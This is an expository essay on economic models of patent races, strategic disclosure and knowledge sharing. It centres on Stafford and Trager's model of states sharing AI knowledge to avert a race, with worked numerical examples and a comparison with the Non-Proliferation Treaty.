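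Some of those rejections could have another cause. The law also made patents and published applications count as prior art from their earliest filing date anywhere in the world, according to the USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Implementing the First Inventor To File Provisions*. This change would make rejections more common in every field, but the comparison with other companies' competitors accounts for it if all fields were equally affected. The measure of lagging is a bigger weakness, since IBM's small share of aircraft patents doesn't show that it was trying to beat Boeing to an invention. The study is good evidence that companies publish more where they have little to patent, and weaker evidence that they do so to stop a particular rival.

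### When it pays to help a rival for nothing

A defensive publication helps the laggard by making the patent harder to get. Giovanni De Fraja's *Strategic Spillovers in Patent Races* (1993) concerns the possibility that a firm may gain by letting its rival learn, depending on what the loser of the race keeps.

Take the memoryless race again, where V is the value of a firm's place and L is what the loser gets. If the rival's hazard rate q rises slightly, V changes at the rate

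(L − V) / (r + p + q)

Helping a rival makes it more likely to win, but also ends the race sooner. The firm therefore gains from a faster rival if coming second (L) is worth more than continuing to compete (V). Under winner-takes-all, L is zero, so nobody helps. In the example with a total prize of 100 million, the firm gains if the loser keeps more than 36.5 million.

The same threshold applies when the leader in the two-stage race considers giving away its first-stage result. If the firms will split the prize equally, the laggard stops working, because it will receive 50 million whenever the leader finishes. The leader must then finish alone, and its position is worth 26.8 million. Giving the result away brings the laggard back to work and raises the value of the leader's position to 34.8 million. The laggard would slightly prefer not to receive the result, since the value of its own position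 falls from 34.9 to 34.8 million.

Structural biologists who lose a race keep about 44 percent of the pair's citations, but expect to keep only about 29 percent. In the two-firm example, a place in the race is worth about 36 million at either split. A scientist who knew the real split would therefore see a gain from helping a rival, while one who believed the expected split would see a loss. Citations are only part of what a scooped scientist loses, so this mistake may contribute to secrecy in the field but can't be assumed to explain it.

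### Patenting a partial result or keeping it secret

If the law allows a patent on a partial result, the firm that finds it can license the result and still control it. But when the firm applies for the patent, its rivals learn that it has the result. In *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025), a leader announces a pending application to influence a follower's decisions. In other races, the leader would prefer that the follower not know about the result.

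Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study a race between two firms to develop a product such as a vaccine. Each firm can work with a slow old technology or look for a faster new one. A firm that finds the new technology can patent it and license it to its rival for the highest fee the rival would accept.

The licence fee depends on what the rival would do without a licence. A rival that knows it is behind may abandon the search and rush the product out with the old technology. If it doesn't know, it may keep searching for something the leader already has. Applying for a patent reveals the leader's discovery to the rival, which can then stop searching and so loses less by refusing a licence.

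An invented example shows when concealment is profitable. The old technology produces a vaccine at a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, and the new one at a rate of 1. A firm searching for the new technology finds it at a rate of 0.4 a year. Each firm spends 2 million dollars a year until the race ends, and can keep using what it has discovered even if its rival patents it first. The table shows the position of a firm that has just found the new technology while its rival has not, with money in millions of dollars. The last row is calculated from the start of the race and assumes that firms make the more profitable choice.

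| | Prize of 40 | Prize of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Research costs that a licence saves the two firms | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Value to the rival of knowing that it is behind | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Finder's payoff from patenting and licensing | 33.0 | 83.0 |
| Finder's payoff from concealing | 32.6 | 84.0 |
| Expected time to the vaccine | 1.75 years | 2.1 years |

A licence saves the same amount of money whatever the prize, because it shortens the race by the same amount. But the information is worth more to the rival when the prize is larger. If the prize is above about 58 million, the finder loses more by informing its rival than it gains from the savings, so it keeps quiet and the vaccine arrives later than it would with the smaller prize.

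Concealment depends on a *prior-use right*, which lets a firm keep using its own discovery after a rival patents it. Without this right, a firm that kept the technology secret might have to buy a licence from a rival that later found and patented it. At a prize of 100 million, concealing would then be worth only 74.3 million, and the finder would patent. Kim and Poggi treat the strength of the right as the probability that it holds up when a rival patents. In the example, concealing is worth more than patenting if that probability is above about 90 percent.

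They conclude that very large rewards combined with strong prior-use rights discourage disclosure and slow innovation. The argument about prior-use rights is convincing, but it may apply to fewer partial results than the model implies, because the American defence protects prior commercial use and a firm may not yet have used an intermediate research result commercially.

The effect of large prizes is less certain, because the model assumes that firms don't discount the future. A licence saves them research costs, but they gain nothing from getting the prize sooner. If firms in the example discount at 5 percent a year, the finder conceals the result only when the prize is above about 151 million. At 10 percent, the rate in the earlier two-firm examples, the finder patents however large the prize is. The risk that very large prizes lead to concealment therefore seems greatest when a race is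 short or the firms are very patient.

Firms can also patent partial results too readily. *Research Races* (Llambias and Murphy, 2026) models an innovation that requires two breakthroughs. A firm can collect a separate reward for the first by patenting it or taking it to market, but this reveals enough for its rival to start on the second. When patent fees are low, a firm may patent the first breakthrough quickly to stop its rival from doing so first. If the second breakthrough is then worth too little on its own, both firms may abandon it. Higher fees can encourage a firm to keep going and patent the two together. But if the complete innovation is valuable enough, Llambias and Murphy recommend low fees, because early disclosure lets both firms work on the second breakthrough.

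### How long to wait before disclosing

A firm that intends to patent still has to choose when. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, an invention's value grows after the breakthrough at a gradually slowing rate, and the first firm to patent ends the race.

Suppose an invention's value grows at 40 percent a year at first, and this rate halves every year. A firm with no rival and a discount rate of 10 percent should wait two years to patent, until growth has slowed to 10 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance each year that a rival will patent first and leave it with nothing, the firm should patent after one year, when growth has slowed to 20 percent. The invention is then worth about 13 percent less than it would have been a year later. When every firm patents earlier for this reason, the risk of losing to a rival rises, and each firm has to patent even earlier.

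Hopenhayn and Squintani call this the fear of pre-emption, and they expect that the US switch to first-inventor-to-file made it more important. Other forces delay disclosure. A firm that keeps its breakthrough secret ignores the money its rivals are still spending on the same search. It may also ignore the benefit to others who could build on its result, especially if it doesn't expect to take part in the next race.

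Stronger patents can lead a firm to disclose a partial result earlier or later. They raise the value of patenting it today, but also the value of waiting to patent a better version. If they raise the value of waiting by more, the firm discloses later.

Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted a version of the model with repeated races to the American seed industry of the late 1980s. They calculated that firms patented too soon, and that research lasting 43 percent longer would have been best for society. Weaker patents would have raised social welfare by 46 percent, mostly by reducing the number of firms in the race from four to two. With the number of firms held constant, the gain was only 5 percent. They couldn't observe how quickly a new seed gains value with further work, so they chose growth figures that matched the industry's research times and returns. The estimate illustrates how much harm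 haste could do, but a government would need better evidence before weakening seed patents.

Scientists face the same choice when they decide how long to develop an idea before publishing it. In *Researchers' Dilemma*, Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti find that improving researchers' ability to discover ideas and improving their ability to develop them have contrasting effects on the quality of their work. One likely reason is that when ideas come faster, a rival is more likely to already have the same one, so waiting is riskier.

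### Sharing when the prize is credit

Scientists compete for credit, and publishing a partial result can earn some of it immediately. The forum post *Openness Norms in AGI Development* summarises two models of this, by the philosophers Remco Heesen and Michael Strevens, and discusses whether they apply to artificial intelligence. As evidence that scientists believe in sharing, it cites a survey in which 91 percent of nearly 2,000 geneticists agreed that one should share all relevant data, though this doesn't show how many of them do.

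In Heesen's model, a scientist who completes one stage of a project can publish it and take the credit, or hide it and get a head start on the next stage. Suppose two equally fast scientists are working on a project with two equally hard stages. If the first to complete stage one publishes, she gets the credit for that stage and an even chance at the credit for the next. If she hides the result, she has a chance at the credit for both stages, but her rival may complete stage one and publish it first. If she expects her rival to publish, publishing is better if stage one earns more than half as much credit as stage two. If she expects her rival to hide results too, publishing is better only if stage one earns more credit than stage two.

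Heesen proves a general version for many scientists and stages. The scientists always share if each stage earns credit in proportion to its difficulty, or if earlier stages earn relatively more. A patent race for a single final prize does not meet this condition, because the early stages earn nothing. The forum post argues that the race to build artificial general intelligence probably doesn't either, since most of the reward would come at the end.

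Strevens instead asks whether scientists would sign a contract to share everything, even if partial results earned no credit. He argues that pooling information raises each team's chance of eventually making a discovery without changing its chance of being first when both teams would eventually make it, so every team should be willing to sign.

For example, suppose one team has a 50 percent chance of eventually succeeding, another has an independent 40 percent chance, and the first team wins 60 percent of the races in which both would succeed. The first team gets the credit 42 percent of the time and the second 28 percent. If pooling raises their chances of eventual success to 60 and 48 percent, the first team gets the credit about 48 percent of the time and the second about 31 percent. Both gain because it is less likely that both will fail.

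The argument requires pooling to help the teams in similar ways, either by raising both teams' chances of discovery or by bringing both forward by the same amount of time. It doesn't apply if pooling helps one team catch up with the other. Strevens also assumes that the teams' chances of eventual success are independent, although he argues that relaxing this assumption would make little difference.

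The requirement that pooling help the teams similarly is hard to meet once one of them is ahead. In the two-stage race, the firm that completes the first stage first wins 83 percent of the time if it keeps the result to itself, and 50 percent if it gives the result to its rival. Teams might still sign a contract at the start, before they know who will lead. But according to the forum post, people who run successful groups tend to think they are more likely than average to win, so even at the start they may expect to lead.

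Pooling can hurt the weaker team even if it doesn't change that team's chance of winning a shared race, one in which both teams would eventually succeed. Suppose the teams' chances of eventual success are 80 and 50 percent, and pooling raises them to 100 and 62.5 percent. The weaker team still wins 40 percent of shared races, but it can no longer win by default, since the stronger team never fails. Its chance of getting the credit falls from 26 to 25 percent. The loss is small, but it means Strevens's result about shared races doesn't guarantee that everyone gains from pooling.

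A contract also has to prevent cheating, because a team does best if it receives everyone else's results and keeps its own secret. In Heesen's model, scientists need no contract because publishing is the best choice for each of them.

### What happens when organisers impose openness

Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani tested compulsory sharing in a two-week programming contest where 733 participants worked on a problem in computational biology. They divided the participants into matched groups that worked separately. In some groups, participants could see and reuse each other's intermediate solutions during the contest, while in others these solutions stayed secret.

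Open disclosure reduced participation and effort but raised average performance, because people concentrated on the approaches already working best. Under secrecy, participants tried a wider range of approaches and their results varied more. A sponsor who wants a reliable improvement to a known method might therefore choose openness. If nobody knows which method will work and only the best solution matters, secrecy could be worth the duplicated effort.

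The drop in effort fits the two-stage race, where automatic sharing of the first-stage result reduces each firm's speed in that stage from 0.352 to 0.113. But the organisers set the disclosure rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether competitors would have shared by choice.

In a laboratory game described in *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu, 2025), players put in more effort overall when nobody had exclusive rights to a discovery. Groups of four players paid to search a map for hidden treasures, which came in clusters of three. The first treasure found in a cluster was worth 320 points and the others 80 each. In one version, only the player who found the first treasure could use its location to look for the other two. In the other version, everyone could. In theory, exclusive rights should encourage players to search for new clusters. Given the game's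 approximate rewards, a player should pay up to about 21 points for such a search with exclusive rights and up to about 18 without them.

Lampert and colleagues attribute this to players giving too little weight to rare events. Exclusive rights make a first discovery more valuable, but most searches for one still fail, and players seem to respond more to the frequent failures than to the occasional large reward. With open access, they can also search near other players' discoveries, where they succeed more often. Participants in the programming contest got less in return for openness, because an intermediate solution helped rivals compete for the same prizes. A player in the treasure game kept the full 320 points for a first discovery whatever the others did next.

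## An agreement to share knowledge in every period

A firm that licenses or publishes a result usually shares it once, and its rivals can then use it as they like. A leader that can share in every period can also stop sharing, so a laggard may hold back now in order to receive more knowledge later. Stafford and Trager built their model of an AI race around this possibility. Their paper seems not to have gone beyond a preliminary draft from July 2022. The results have probably not been peer reviewed, since neither the Centre for the Governance of AI's page for the paper nor a list of Trager's publications at CERIS, a Brussels institute, names a journal.

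### Moves and payoffs

Two states each have a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and one starts G units ahead. The milestone is transformative AI, which lies at some unknown level above the leader's stock. Each period has four steps:

- Each state decides whether to research, at a cost of 1.
- Both learn who has made a discovery, which adds one unit of knowledge, and who has caused a failure, such as an accident that harms both states.
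- Both learn whether a discovery has reached the milestone, which ends the race.
- If the race goes on, the state with more knowledge decides how much of its lead to share, from nothing to all of it.

The table lists the other quantities and their values in Stafford and Trager's main example. All payoffs are multiples of the cost of one period's research.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
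| ν | Chance that a state doing research makes a discovery in a period | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a discovery beyond the leader's stock is the milestone | 0.1 |
| α | Benefit per period from one unit of knowledge | 0.9 |
| τ | Winner's gain in each period after the milestone | 1 |
| κ | Loser's cost in each period after the milestone | 4 |
| λφ | Expected harm to each state from one state's research in a period (cost of a failure, λ, times its probability, φ) | 0.25 |
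| δ | Weight on a payoff one period later | 0.95 |

If both states have a unit of knowledge, each gets α/2 from it in every period. If only the leader has it, the leader gets the full α. Sharing a unit therefore permanently moves α/2 per period from the leader to the laggard.

With these values, a leader doing research reaches the milestone with probability 0.04 in each period, so it takes 25 periods on average. A laggard can't reach the milestone until it has caught up, because the leader has already passed the levels between them.

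### What each side promises

Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, so the gap between them never changes. If the leader has 12 units and the laggard has 10, and the leader discovers a thirteenth, it hands over the eleventh. The leader keeps the discovery that reaches the milestone.

The leader is guaranteed to win. The laggard advances at the same average pace as if it were doing its own research, without paying for any. Both also face half the expected harm, since only one of them is testing new technology and the units it shares have already proved safe.

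If the leader withholds a unit after a discovery, or the laggard does any research, both states go back to racing and never cooperate again. Game theorists call this a *grim trigger*, the same kind of threat that the two laboratories used to hold each other to a slow pace. The race that follows is either a *Perpetual Race*, in which both states research until one of them reaches the milestone, or a *Limited Race*, in which the laggard quits for good once it is far enough behind.

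### When each side keeps its promise

Each side compares the agreement with the race that would follow a breach. Counting only changes from where the states now stand, the agreement is worth C₁ to the leader and C₂ to the laggard at the start of a period:

C₁ = [−1 − λφ + (δν/(1−δ)) × ((1−θ)α/2 + θ(α+τ))] / [1 − δ(1−νθ)]

C₂ = [−λφ + (δν/(1−δ)) × ((1−θ)α/2 − θκ)] / [1 − δ(1−νθ)]

The numerator of each formula covers the cost of research, the expected harm from failures and the lasting effect of a possible discovery in a single period. Dividing by the denominator extends this over all the periods until the milestone is reached.

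The leader's temptation comes just after a discovery, when it has to hand over a unit. Doing so costs α/2 in every later period, or α/(2(1−δ)) in total. If it refuses, it starts a race with a lead of G + 1. Let R₁ be the value of a race to the leader and R₂ its value to the laggard, each depending on the gap. The leader keeps sharing if

C₁ − α/(2(1−δ)) ≥ R₁(G + 1)

The laggard can break the agreement at the start of any period by doing research, which starts a race at the current gap. It stays out if

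C₂ ≥ R₂(G)

In the example, C₁ is 37.2. Handing over a unit reduces this by 9.0, leaving the leader with 28.2 if it shares. C₂ is −2.4, because the laggard expects to lose to the leader eventually. The value of a race depends on how the gap might change. In each period there is a 24 percent chance that only the leader makes a discovery and a 24 percent chance that only the laggard does. Otherwise the gap stays the same. Accounting for these possible changes gives the following values.

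| Gap | Leader shares | Leader withholds and races | Laggard stays out | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.2 | 24.9 | −2.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 28.2 | 27.3 | −2.4 | −4.7 |
| 3 | 28.2 | 28.7 | −2.4 | −8.2 |
| Very large | 28.2 | 30.5 | −2.4 | −12.7 |

Stafford and Trager report that both sides keep the agreement only when the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large, which they call the *Goldilocks effect*. At a gap of 1, the laggard would rather race. At a gap of 2, both keep the agreement. At a gap of 3 or more, the leader withholds knowledge because the laggard is no longer much of a threat.

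A court could extend the agreement to larger gaps by enforcing it. At the start of a period, before any discovery, the agreement is worth 37.2 to the leader and a race is worth at most 30.5, however far ahead the leader is, so the leader would sign a binding contract at any gap. Without one, a leader that makes a discovery when the laggard is far behind would rather keep it than share it, and the laggard knows this in advance.

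### How much ordinary discoveries are worth

The Goldilocks effect depends on α, the benefit of ordinary AI advances. In their first proposition, Stafford and Trager show that if α is low enough, a large enough gap always keeps the laggard from researching. They call this the *Hopeless Laggard effect*, and it can happen in two ways.

A distant laggard may give up because it has almost no chance of reaching the milestone first. It therefore researches only if ordinary discoveries cover the cost of the work and of its own failures, which in the example requires an α of at least 0.33.

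If α is higher than that, the laggard keeps researching, but the leader may still share knowledge to get it to stop. Each period, the leader gains α/2 by withholding a unit of knowledge, but suffers expected harm of λφ if the laggard does its own research. When the laggard is very far behind, the leader has no fear of losing the race, so only these two effects matter. It then shares only to avoid the laggard's accidents, and does so if α is at most 2λφ, which is 0.5 here.

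Between 0.5 and about 1.03, the agreement holds only at some middle gap, as it does at Stafford and Trager's value of 0.9. Above that, it fails at every gap, because ordinary knowledge is too valuable to give away or forgo. Such an agreement is therefore least likely to hold in a field where each advance is immediately profitable.

In their second proposition, Stafford and Trager give conditions that are jointly sufficient for the Goldilocks effect: discoveries are frequent, α is in a middle range, each discovery is unlikely to be the milestone, and the stakes (τ + κ) are high. They derived the proposition partly from numerical computation, so it has weaker support than a full proof would provide.

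### Why higher stakes can help

A bigger prize can make cooperation easier. When Stafford and Trager shrink the prize by lowering κ, the penalty for losing, from 4 to 1 and change nothing else, the agreement fails at every gap.

With a lower κ, the agreement fails because the leader does better by withholding its knowledge. At a gap of 1, sharing is still worth 28.2 to the leader, but withholding is now worth 29.4, up from 24.9. The leader shares only because it fears the laggard might catch up, and a lower κ reduces what it loses if that happens. The laggard would keep to the agreement, since staying out of the race is now worth 23.5 to it and racing only 21.0. Both states would still prefer a binding agreement to a race at every gap, but nobody can hold the leader to one.

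Higher stakes help at only some gaps, however, because they also give the laggard more reason to race. The next table shows which values of κ sustain the agreement at each gap, with the rest of the example unchanged.

| Gap | Values of κ at which both sides keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 to 5.8 |
| 3 | 5.1 to 12.4 |
| 4 | 8.8 to 24.2 |

Raising the stakes moves the range of workable gaps outwards. Two states with a gap of 2 can keep the agreement when κ is 4 but not when it is 8, whereas at a gap of 3 the reverse is true. If the rivals came to believe that transformative AI mattered far more than they had thought, a working agreement could therefore collapse without either side having moved ahead. (No gap works when κ is between 2.1 and 3.0, but this is probably because the model counts knowledge in whole units.)

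The result also depends on letting the leader continue its research. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence in which a frontrunner that pauses gives up part of its chance of winning. The more a loser forfeits, the worse a catastrophe has to be before the frontrunner will pause. Stafford and Trager's leader shares knowledge it has already used and keeps its place in the race, so higher stakes don't increase what it gives up under the agreement.

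### When one side can't see what the other is doing

So far, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this in two extensions, one for each side.

In the first, the laggard can research in secret. It can't use its findings openly, and a failure would expose the research. But the research might let it catch up with the leader, and if it finds nothing, the knowledge the leader regularly shares keeps it from falling further behind. Stafford and Trager found by computation that the laggard cheats for some parameter values and not others. It is more likely to comply if the milestone is many periods away, or if failures are likely or damaging.

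In the main example, the agreement would probably not survive. A laggard two units behind that researches secretly for one period has a 24 percent chance of making a discovery while the leader makes none. That would leave it only one unit behind, where it prefers to race. With the values above, secret research is worth trying unless the chance of a revealing failure exceeds about 45 percent a period.

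Stafford and Trager suggest that small-scale cheating may matter little, and might even help by making laggards more willing to join. They also argue that large-scale cheating would be hard to hide, since a state would have to hire people and acquire resources. Both points are reasonable when the gap consists of many small steps, but less reassuring when one secret discovery is enough to change the laggard's mind.

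Slow detection causes a similar problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where firms agree to pace their development but don't share knowledge. A firm that breaks the agreement can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. Faster detection makes pacing possible under more conditions. One method described in the paper is to have evaluators work inside a company.

In Stafford and Trager's other extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries and so can't tell when a unit is due. The states instead agree that the leader will share one unit every K periods. Because discoveries are random, the gap between the states drifts. Suppose the leader makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, starts two units ahead and must share a unit every third period. There is a 1 percent chance that it discovers nothing in nine periods and can't make the third transfer. The laggard can't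 tell bad luck from cheating, so the agreement ends either way. Stafford and Trager still found cases in which both sides keep to the timetable, mostly when ν and α are in a middle range and the milestone is probably far off.

Each extension removes monitoring of one side but keeps the other fully observable. Neither extension covers two states that cannot observe each other, which is a more realistic description of rival governments.

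### Paying in knowledge and paying in money

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race may not work. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments can fail too, because the gap grows while the leader researches and the laggard doesn't.

Suppose a laggard would give up at a gap of 5 even without being paid. The leader then has no reason to keep paying once the gap reaches 5. If discoveries arrive every two and a half periods on average, a laggard at a gap of 4 can expect only two or three more payments, so it may do better to start racing while it still has a chance. The leader anticipates this and stops paying at 4, which gives the laggard a reason to race at 3. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the states never make a deal.

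Sharing knowledge avoids this because the gap stays the same, and the laggard remains as dangerous as it was at the start. Stafford and Trager found that when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the milestone is far off, sharing works where payments fail. If discoveries are rare, payments can also work, because even a laggard close to giving up can expect the money to last a long time.

In other cases, only money works, and the main example seems to be one of them when the gap is large. Sharing fails at that gap, but a steady payment could work. A period of research is worth about 2.2 more to a distant laggard than it costs, and it reduces the leader's payoff by about 3.7 through lost exclusivity and expected accidents. Any steady payment between those amounts would leave both better off. The laggard's threat to research wouldn't fade, because α is high enough that it never gives up. Knowledge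 therefore has the greatest advantage over money when the laggard would eventually give up.

Stafford and Trager also mention the option of letting the laggard use the leader's systems without learning how they work. They don't model it, but its effect would probably be more like that of money than of shared knowledge, because the gap would keep growing.

Sharing also gives the leader leverage over the laggard only if the laggard can't get the knowledge some other way. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), algorithms reach the laggard without anyone's permission, and they reach it faster the further behind it is. The leader therefore has less to withhold as a punishment.

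### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a test

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). As they read it, the nuclear powers offered civilian nuclear technology, and in return the other states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 of a vast increase in the number of nuclear states. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about forty could build them.

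The negotiations fit this reading fairly well. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to being permanently divided from the nuclear powers, and several of them were thought capable of building a bomb within a few years. The superpowers began revising the draft in 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it only after they added guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Article IV commits the parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

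Other historical work supports the idea that states without nuclear weapons shaped the treaty's text. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on nuclear diplomacy from 1958 to 1970, concludes that these states were able to write their preferences into it. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, declassified records show that American officials tried to prevent Mexican amendments late in the General Assembly debate and partly failed.

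But states can ask for technology and still stay in a treaty for other reasons. In 2014, the political scientist Dane Swango argued that the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to share nuclear technology with some states that stayed outside the treaty. Reviewers at ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, wrote that recent historical work in the journal where Swango published challenges the familiar story of a bargain.

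Swango's second point is more damaging to the model, because a laggard that gets the same help whether or not it researches has no reason to hold back from research. Stafford and Trager answer that the promise of civilian technology was essential to persuading other states to accept the treaty. The record of the negotiations supports this, but it doesn't show that a state would lose the help by breaking its own promise.

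The treaty's text doesn't settle this either. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*, negotiators rejected proposals to require specific transfers of information and materials, and the final wording of Article IV was ambiguous. But in the model, each side knows exactly what the leader must share and when.

The condition seems to have become firmer after India's nuclear explosion in 1974. Stafford and Trager cite work by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that most major suppliers then began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join. If so, the exchange in the model fits the years after 1974 better than the signing of the treaty itself.

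Stafford and Trager acknowledge evidence that civilian help brought states closer to the bomb, citing Matthew Kroenig and Matthew Fuhrmann among others. The two scholars studied different things. Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), found that *sensitive* nuclear transfers are an important cause of proliferation. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* of his later work, he defines these as state-sponsored transfers of technology critical for building weapons, including bomb designs, weapons-grade material and fuel-cycle facilities. At a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event, he argued that helping with a light water reactor is less of a threat. His results are evidence against sharing steps close to the milestone, and much weaker evidence against sharing ordinary civilian technology.

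Fuhrmann's 2009 study is a bigger problem for the analogy because it covered agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation, and it found that states that received such help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. He also found that joining the NPT made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. Both findings can be true, because a promise not to build weapons could offset some of the danger of the help that comes with it. But the states most willing to join were probably those with no interest in the bomb, so the second finding may overstate the treaty's effect. The article *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a robust debate about whether the regime has done more harm than good.

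As the draft treaty neared approval, a State Department analyst pointed out that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under it, then withdraw and quickly build a weapon. The National Security Archive presents this as a weakness in the treaty. In Stafford and Trager's model, however, this option sustains the agreement, because the leader would soon stop sharing knowledge with a laggard that could no longer threaten to race.

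The biggest difference from the model is that the milestone had already been reached, since five states had the bomb by 1968. Stafford and Trager treat this as a simple case of their model in which the leader reaches the milestone immediately. But in the model neither state makes any further moves after the milestone, so there would be no agreement left to keep. A sixth nuclear power would also still get a bomb, whereas a state that comes second in the model only incurs the loss κ. The treaty is better evidence that states with a dangerous technology will share a related one in exchange for restraint than that rivals can keep up such an exchange while all of them are still trying to be first.

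### Sharing with a rival that arms

In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard can use shared knowledge against the leader only by racing to the milestone. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) studies a laggard that can spend its gains on weapons.

In their model, each of two countries divides what it can produce between guns and butter. In peace, each consumes its own butter, but in conflict they pool the butter and divide it in proportion to their guns. Before this, the leader decides whether to give the laggard its technology, which would raise the laggard's output of both. Suppose that conflict is certain and that the leader can produce 100 units in all.

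| What the laggard can produce | Leader's guns | Laggard's guns | Butter the leader ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.9 | 5 | 64.2 |
| 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A laggard that can produce no more than 33.3 units puts everything into guns, so any improvement in its technology hurts the leader. Above 33.3 units, further improvement also leads it to make more butter, some of which the leader can win. A full transfer raises the laggard's capacity to 100 units and gives the leader 50. The leader is therefore willing to make a full transfer only if the laggard starts above 12.5 units, so it would help one that starts at 60 but not one that starts at 5.

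The leader is willing to help more laggards when conflict is less likely. If the chance of conflict is only one half, the starting level below which it refuses to help falls to about 5. The leader is less willing to help a laggard that can't make full use of the technology. If the laggard could get no further than 60, the leader would refuse to help it if it started below 22.5.

Like Stafford and Trager, Camacho and colleagues conclude that leaders refuse to share knowledge when the gap is large, but for a different reason. Stafford and Trager's leader refuses because a distant laggard isn't dangerous enough to justify sharing knowledge to keep it from racing. In Camacho and colleagues' guns-and-butter model, the leader refuses because sharing would make a weak rival dangerous. The models differ more when the gap is small, where Camacho and colleagues' leader shares without getting anything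 in return and Stafford and Trager's laggard may reject the agreement in order to race.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the leader gets in return. In Camacho and colleagues' model, the leader makes a single transfer and can't ask the laggard to limit its weapons. If it could require restraint in exchange for help, it might share with some of the laggards it now refuses. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader would need a stronger reason to share if every unit of knowledge it handed over also strengthened the laggard's army. An agreement that covers only AI research might then be too narrow to last.

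Willingness to share also depends on the kind of technology. Camacho and colleagues find that when a technology improves only civilian production, the leader is always willing to share, but the laggard may refuse. Better civilian technology would lead the laggard to arm less and the leader to arm more, which could leave the laggard worse off. Nuclear reactors fall between civilian and military technology, since knowledge of civilian nuclear energy can also make it easier to build a bomb.

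Camacho and colleagues tested their theory on patents that inventors filed abroad between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions as a sign of possible conflict. Among pairs of leaders and laggards under sanctions, doubling the difference in their patent counts was associated with about 6 percent fewer patents flowing from leader to laggard. Doubling the laggard's own patents, which the study used to measure how much technology it can absorb, was associated with about 17 percent more patents flowing to it from the leader.

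Both results have the predicted sign, but they are indirect evidence. A foreign patent legally protects an invention in another country, and its owner may file one without teaching anybody there how to use the invention. Companies usually decide whether to file, while in the theory governments make the decision. The result for absorption also lost statistical significance when Camacho and colleagues compared only the top quarter of patenting countries with the bottom quarter, the pairs with the widest gaps.

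## Which patent race assumptions fail once rivals can share in every period

Stafford and Trager say their model differs from patent races because rivals "have the opportunity — and sometimes the incentive — to share knowledge in each period". They add that research brings benefits before anyone reaches the milestone, and that some discoveries cause harm that spreads to every rival. If they are right, conclusions from patent race models may not apply to AI. But economists added licences to these models in the 1980s, so it matters which of the differences are new and which change the results.

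### What changes when sharing is always possible

In a race without sharing, the gap between the rivals depends on effort and luck. With sharing, the leader can also choose the gap. Under the agreement Stafford and Trager model, the leader shares just enough knowledge after each discovery to keep the gap constant, so the laggard's stock of knowledge no longer shows how much research the laggard has done.

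Payoffs along the way matter even more in their main example. The table splits the value of the agreement to each side into its parts, in multiples of the cost of one period's research. (The laggard's column is slightly off because of rounding.)

| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discoveries | 42.8 | 35.0 |
| Winning or losing the race to the milestone | 8.6 | −34.5 |
| Cost of research | −11.4 | 0 |
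| Expected harm from failures | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Total | 37.2 | −2.4 |

Most of the leader's gain comes from ordinary discoveries. If these were worthless on their own, like the intermediate result in Grossman and Shapiro's race, the leader's total would be −5.6, and research would not be worth its cost. The laggard's gain from shared knowledge almost exactly offsets its expected loss from the leader winning.

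A laggard that quits a standard patent race gets nothing from then on. When rivals can share in every period, it keeps receiving knowledge for as long as it stays out, so it can do better by not racing. It gets the knowledge in return for staying out, whereas a licensee pays a fee and usually goes on competing.

Courts can enforce a licence, but no court can enforce an agreement between two rival states, so the states have to enforce it themselves by punishing breaches. In some of Fudenberg and colleagues' races, a firm quits if it sees that a rival has even a small lead. In Stafford and Trager's model, by contrast, each state needs to see what the other is doing to respond to a breach, so better information can help them avoid a race.

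### Making the first-stage result free to both

The two-stage race shows how sharing affects effort when neither firm has promised anything in return. Suppose both firms receive the first-stage result as soon as either one completes that stage. They still set their speeds separately and compete for the $100 million prize in the final stage.

Either firm's success now moves both into the final stage, where each place is worth V11, or 30.4 million. If the firms work at speeds p and q, a place in the first stage is worth

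V = ((p + q)V11 − c(p)) / (r + p + q)

and the rule for choosing speed is c'(p) = V11 − V. With two equal firms and the same costs and discount rate as before, this becomes

150p² + 10p − 3.04 = 0

so each firm works at 0.113.

| | Ordinary race | First-stage result free to both |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per firm in the first stage | 0.352 | 0.113 |
| Expected length of the first stage | 1.4 years | 4.4 years |
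| Expected time to the final discovery | 3.1 years | 5.1 years |
| Expected first-stage spending per firm | 7.7 million | 2.0 million |
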